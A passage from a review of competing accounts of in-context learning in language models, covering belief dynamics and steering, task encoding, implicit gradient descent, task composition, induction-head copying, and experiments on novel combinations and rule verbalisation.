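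Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the Bayesian idea into a formula for a model's behaviour. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with answers that fit a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also added a steering vector for the persona at various strengths. Their formula for the log-odds that the model's next answer fits the persona is

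log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering vector, and b reflects how probable the persona was at the start. The other letters are fitted constants. Each further example adds less than the one before, because the exponent is below 1.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even when the square root of N reaches 4, which takes 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the square root only has to reach 2, so 4 examples are enough. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

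This is strong evidence that examples and steering vectors can partly substitute for each other. But both push the model towards the same persona, so their additivity doesn't show whether a subject and a relation add. Bigelow and colleagues tested only yes-or-no answers, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. The formula also can't predict the result of an untried pairing without a value of b for that pairing.

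### Identifying a task and carrying it out

Han and colleagues propose that a model's early layers encode which task the prompt shows, and its later layers decode this by applying a procedure for that task. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations per prompt. In one group of tasks, the model had to find the first word in a sentence that was a given part of speech, such as a noun. In the other, it had to apply a logical operation to two binary numbers. The prompts never named the part of speech or the operation.

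To measure the encoding, they took the state just before the answer and found the ten most similar states from other prompts. A state counted as decodable if most of those ten came from the same task. They then trained either the first or the last ten layers of the model, or changed the prompt to provide more help:

| | Parts of speech: decodable | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary numbers: decodable | Binary numbers: accuracy |
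|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 25.5% | 43% | 26.2% |
| First ten layers trained | 95% | 69.4% | 85% | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers trained | 68% | 33.9% | 43% | 66.3% |
| More helpful prompt | 97% | 34.4% | 90% | 57.2% |

Training the early layers helped most, as the account predicts. But identifying a task is evidently not enough to do it, because the model got only about a third of the answers right even when the more helpful prompt made the part of speech almost perfectly decodable. Training the last layers also raised accuracy on binary numbers by 40 points without changing how decodable the operation was.

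To translate colour words into Spanish, the early layers would have to encode the pairing of colours with Spanish, and the later layers would need a procedure that works on it. Han and colleagues don't discuss whether a procedure learned for other pairings would work for this one. When they trained small transformers on overlapping artificial tasks, the tasks' internal states never fully separated. This would happen if the tasks' representations shared parts, but also if the models confused the tasks.

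### Learning a predictor from the examples

A model might also fit a mapping to the demonstrations, as one fits a line to data. Its activations would then perform the steps of a learning method such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce its error.

Take a prompt that pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and then gives 3 as the query. Start with the guess y = wx with w = 0, and let the error be half the sum of (y − wx)² over the demonstrations. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to

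w = η Σ xy

With η = 0.2, w is 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer can do the same calculation in one pass. It multiplies the query by each demonstration's x to get a weight, then adds up the weighted y values and multiplies by η, which gives 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. The same sum over demonstrations leads to the rank limit on single task vectors.

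Li and colleagues note that the theory usually relies on simplifications such as linear attention, and that most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. Han and colleagues trained one such transformer and found that it could both select a task and learn a predictor. Each prompt contained 20 input-output pairs. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and its output was a weighted sum of four of them plus noise. There were four possible sets of positions for those four numbers, but the weights were new in every prompt, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

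Early in training, the transformer's errors resembled those of a regression on all 16 inputs. Then its internal states for one of the four sets separated from the rest, and its errors on that set began to resemble those of a regression on only four inputs, which needs far fewer examples. At this stage, patching in the average state of a set from the other cluster greatly increased the error, but patching between the three sets that still shared a cluster increased it only a little. By the end of training, all four sets had separated, and patching in the wrong one always increased the error. So the transformer selected the set of inputs and calculated the weights.

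But separate task representations aren't always necessary. Han and colleagues trained another transformer on several families of regression problems. It did well on three of them, even though its states for those three overlapped heavily and it used many of the same attention heads for each. Apparently one method was enough for all three, so separating them would have helped little.

On the predictor account, a model could learn to translate colours into Spanish as easily as it learns a pairing it has often seen, provided that the demonstrations determine the mapping. Demonstrations don't determine the mapping for stored facts such as currencies, so the account is more plausible for mappings that the prompt itself defines.

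### Composing tasks the model already knows

Li and colleagues argue that a model can select several known tasks and chain them together. For example, it might classify a review as positive and then replace "positive" with an unrelated word such as "tang". If τ_2 is the classification and τ_1 the replacement, the probability of response r to prompt p is

P(r | p) = Σ_x P(r | x, τ_1) × P(x | p, τ_2)

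where x is the intermediate result, here "positive" or "negative". The chain can be new to the model even if both steps are familiar.

They tested this account against the other two in Llama 2, using product reviews, film reviews and news articles that the model had to classify. They altered the tasks in two ways:

| Version | Invented example | Result in Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels replaced | "lovely phone" → "tang" | Average score above 80% |
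| Text replaced | "brick seven" → "positive" | Near or below chance |

The replacements were consistent within a prompt, so the demonstrations contained enough information to learn from. The score is averaged over classes and accounts for both missed and false answers. Random guessing scored 41%.

Models' success with replaced labels is evidence against the view that they select a whole task seen in training, since the training text almost certainly didn't contain these tasks. A defender of task selection could reply that the training text did contain many examples of arbitrary labeling, and that "sort these into two groups with the given names" is a familiar task. Whether the finding refutes this view depends on how broadly one defines a task.

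The failure with replaced text is weaker evidence against learning a predictor. Li and colleagues argue that a general learning method should succeed on both versions because they are essentially the same task. But replacing the text prevents the model from using what it knows about the words' meanings, whereas replacing two labels leaves it only two new words to learn. A simple statistical classifier with no prior knowledge of English reached only about 50% on the replaced text. The model could still learn a predictor in context if it relies on word meanings to do so, since this alteration removes them.

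To find out whether the model composes the two steps, Li and colleagues tested the replacement step by itself. They generated 500 random sets of replacements (such as "positive" → "tang") per dataset and gave the model 32 demonstrations of each set. When the model did better on a set alone, it also tended to do better on the full task with those replacements, but the correlations were modest (0.34 to 0.42). This could mean that the model uses the replacement as a step, or that some words are harder for it to produce, which would lower both scores.

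The model did better when the replacement labels were related to the originals. On DBpedia, which has many more classes, it scored 96% when each label was replaced with a synonym, 85% with an antonym and 60% with a random word. Li and colleagues then took synonyms of synonyms until the link was no longer apparent, turning "positive" into "tang" and "negative" into "or". The model still scored above 90% on such pairs, but with only two labels it also scored 93% on random pairs, so this result doesn't show that it followed the chain of synonyms.

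In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) argue that ordinary language is full of operations that can be combined, and that in-context learning consists of recombining them. They trained transformers on artificial text with this structure, and the transformers could then do a range of tasks in context. They could also decode the input's compositional structure from the transformers' representations using probes, but this doesn't show that the transformers used it.

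Composed task selection is the account most similar to the concept-and-relation split, because both explain a new task as a combination of known parts. In Li and colleagues' account, both parts are transformations, and the model applies one to the result of the other, whereas in the concept-and-relation split one part, the concept, is the thing to transform. Translating colours into Spanish could count as a composition if the model first identifies the colour that "green" names and then finds the Spanish word for it.

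Li and colleagues also make no claim about directions in activation space. A model could store "classify, then replace the label" as the sum of two vectors, as a single inseparable pattern, or across several tokens. If the parallelogram calculation failed at every layer, that would be evidence against the additive formula but not against composed task selection.

### Copying from earlier in the prompt

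An induction circuit lets a model repeat patterns from its prompt without understanding them. It consists of two kinds of attention head. Suppose the text contains "apple bird" and later "apple" again:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each word to the next position, so the state at "bird" now records that "apple" came before it.
2. At the second "apple", an induction head looks for positions that record "apple" as the previous word. It finds "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

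In its simplest form, this circuit can't answer a query that hasn't appeared before, such as "Japan" after examples about France and Italy. Looser versions could match similar words instead of identical ones. But even exact repetition is harder for models than the mechanism suggests. In Li and colleagues' test with replaced DBpedia labels, the demonstrations always contained the exact pair the model needed, so perfect copying would have scored 100%. The model scored only 60% on random pairs. It scored much higher on synonyms, which suggests that it also relied on meaning.

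Induction heads matter for the hypothesis because they can produce results that look like evidence for an internal map. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid, such as "apple bird milk sand", in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. The model learned to continue with a valid neighbour. They then averaged the model's states for each word at layer 26 and plotted the averages along the two directions with the most variance. After about 1,400 words, the plot looked like the grid.

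One prompt arranged ten words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. At layer 6, the model's representations of the two words were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the prompt. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest directions in the representations still followed the usual order of the week, and the next two followed the scrambled order.

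Park and colleagues conclude that reorganising its representations allows the model to do the task. Their evidence is that shortly before accuracy rose, the states of neighbouring words had already moved about as close together as they would get. They argue that copying neighbours from the prompt, an alternative they considered, wouldn't explain the reorganisation.

Previous-token heads could explain it, however. Suppose three words lie in a line, apple–bird–milk, and start with vectors that are all equally far apart. Now add to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, which is roughly what a previous-token head does over a long random walk:

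| Word | Original vector | After adding neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0) | (½, 1, ½) |
| milk | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

"Bird" is now exactly halfway between "apple" and "milk". The vectors form the right line, although nothing in the calculation represents a map. The same procedure turns 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid.

A later study reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested this explanation by disabling attention heads. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell sharply but the grid remained. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, the grid broke up and accuracy stopped improving with more text. Disabling 32 random heads did little harm. The grid is therefore not enough for good performance, and it may be a by-product of the copying circuit.

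The grid may still be useful. Disabling previous-token heads removes both the grid and the information that induction heads need, so it can't separate their effects. Park and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which changing the states along the plotted directions affected the model's predictions, although this might just make it harder for the model to recognise the current word. And previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, which doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. Still, a neat arrangement of states can arise without the model using it, whether it is a grid or a parallelogram of countries and currencies.

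### A missing combination

Copying and recombining usually lead to the same answer, so researchers need a task on which they differ. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed one with invented words. A prompt first gives the ending for each of four properties, for example "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations:

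| | one | many |
|---|---|---|
| small | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| big | zud-or-um | ? |

The model has to give the form for "big many wug". Applying both endings gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new words and endings, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models and measured how they divided their probability between the correct and the copied form. Six put at least 70% of it on the copied form, eight put at most 30% on it, and three were in between. They also checked how often the correct form ranked first among the four possible combinations, and how often the model wrote it without being given any options. These are some of the results:

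| Model | Probability on the copied form | Correct form ranks first | Writes the correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3 1.7B did far better than Pythia 12B.

They also blocked the last token's attention to parts of the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, the copied form was about eight times as probable as the correct one before the blocking. When they blocked attention to the ending of the closest example, the correct form became about 13 times as probable as the copied one. In Qwen3 8B, blocking attention to the word "many" in the query made the copied form more probable. So copying and combining can compete within one model.

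One of their experiments resembles the swaps of subject and relation. They ran a second prompt that asked for the other value, for example "one" instead of "many", and copied the state at that word into the original run. Every model tended to switch to the new combination if the prompt had already shown it, but the Pythia models rarely produced the combination missing from the prompt. A model can therefore represent a part well enough for a swap to work and still fail to use it in a new combination.

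Checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2 7B show a similar gap. The model could give the right ending for each single property after 338 billion tokens. Between 336 and 630 billion, the requested property began to influence its answers more than the closest example did. But the model chose the missing form more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and wrote it with any regularity only after about 3.6 trillion. The order changed when Yang and colleagues used short codes instead of word endings. The model could then write the missing combination well before it could reliably write the ones it had been shown.

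Training can speed this up. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B and replaced 3% of its text with documents that define endings and then prompt for combinations. After 50 million tokens, the probability of the copied form had fallen from 82% to almost zero, and the model wrote the missing form 56% of the time. In a smaller model, documents that showed every combination worked as well as documents that left some out, so the model didn't need practice with missing combinations. Suppressing the heads that favoured copying didn't make the model produce the missing form. The trained skill also didn't carry over to other tests of composition, which suggests that models learned something specific to this format.

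The test separates copying a whole combination from putting one together, but it doesn't rule out copying in smaller pieces. A model could get every answer right by finding and copying the ending for "big" and then the ending for "many", without any general representation of how properties combine. Both endings are in the prompt, whereas in the Spanish example the model couldn't copy "verde" and would have to combine a domain and a relation that it knows from training.

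### Getting the answer without being able to state the rule

If a model infers a task from its parts, we might expect it to be able to name them. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested this with rules about objects that have seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule might be "yes if the temperature is high and the pressure is low or medium". Other rules required only one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them. Each prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule.

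Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters predicted the labels of new objects with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When researchers had the models state the rule and then applied it to the same objects, accuracy was only 50% to 63%. No model ever listed exactly the relevant attributes. They usually named almost all of them.

This gap may exist because the models compared each new object with similar examples, which would often give the right label without any rule. It doesn't show that the models had the right rule inside and couldn't put it into words, because they made many errors that a model using the right rule would not have made.

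Liu and colleagues next told the models some of the parts. Naming the relevant attributes helped only with rules that required all conditions, where the models' stated rules were then correct 19% to 84% of the time. Giving both the attributes and their permitted levels raised the share of correct rules to at least 81% for rules that required all conditions or any one of them. Those rules have no other parts, so the models only had to repeat the hint. When the researchers added one wrong level for each attribute, the models' success fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, often to below 20%. The models seem to have relied on the hint more than on the examples that contradicted it.

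A model can also state a rule correctly without being able to apply it. After training only to state rules, Qwen2.5-7B stated 96% of new ones correctly, but its prediction accuracy fell to chance. After training on both skills, it was at least 97% accurate at each. A model's description of a task is therefore poor evidence of how it represents the task, and asking it to name "capital of" wouldn't reveal whether it stores the relation separately from the country.

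### What the accounts predict for an untried pairing

No one has tested all of these accounts on a new pairing of a familiar domain and a familiar relation. Some of the predictions below appear in the literature, at least for new tasks in general, and the others are inferences from the mechanism each account proposes.

| Account | Prediction for colours into Spanish | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
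| Selecting a whole known task | Performs at chance, or does the most similar known task instead | Chance: stated by Li and colleagues, who reject the account. Similar task: inferred |
| Selecting with separate beliefs about domain and relation | Succeeds, but may need more examples than for a common pairing | Inferred |
| Belief dynamics | Improves along an S-shaped curve, from an unknown starting point | Curve: stated by Bigelow and colleagues for personas. Pairing: inferred |
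| Encoding, then decoding | Succeeds if the model encodes the pairing and a learned procedure works on it | Inferred |
| Composing known tasks | Succeeds if known steps lead to the answer, and does better the better it knows the steps | Stated by Li and colleagues for classification with new labels. Domain and relation: inferred |
| Learning a predictor | Succeeds if the examples determine the mapping, whether or not the parts are familiar | Inferred |
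| Copying | Reuses an answer or part of one from the closest example | Stated by Yang and colleagues for word endings. Translation: inferred |
| Concept plus relation | Succeeds, and so does a state built from the other three pairings | Follows from the hypothesis |

A correct "verde" would be evidence against selection among whole tasks and against simple copying, but it wouldn't distinguish between most of the remaining accounts. The account in the last row also predicts something about the model's internal state that the others neither require nor exclude.

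Several accounts can be true of the same model because they explain different things. Task selection describes what the model infers, induction and gradient descent describe how it might compute its answer, and the concept-and-relation split describes how it stores what it has inferred. For example, a model could use attention to collect evidence from the demonstrations, infer "into Spanish" by Bayesian updating, and store it as a direction. Bigelow and colleagues combine inference with storage by treating a belief as a position along a direction, and the theory of Bu and colleagues combines them through learned task vectors.

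Other accounts conflict only if each is supposed to explain every task. A model can retrieve "yen" from its weights, fit the slope of a line from examples and copy a repeated phrase in the same prompt. The claim that models select whole tasks is harder to reconcile with the claim that they compose tasks from parts. If a model can do only the pairings of concept and relation it saw in training, it doesn't recombine the parts, even if they are neatly separated in its activations.
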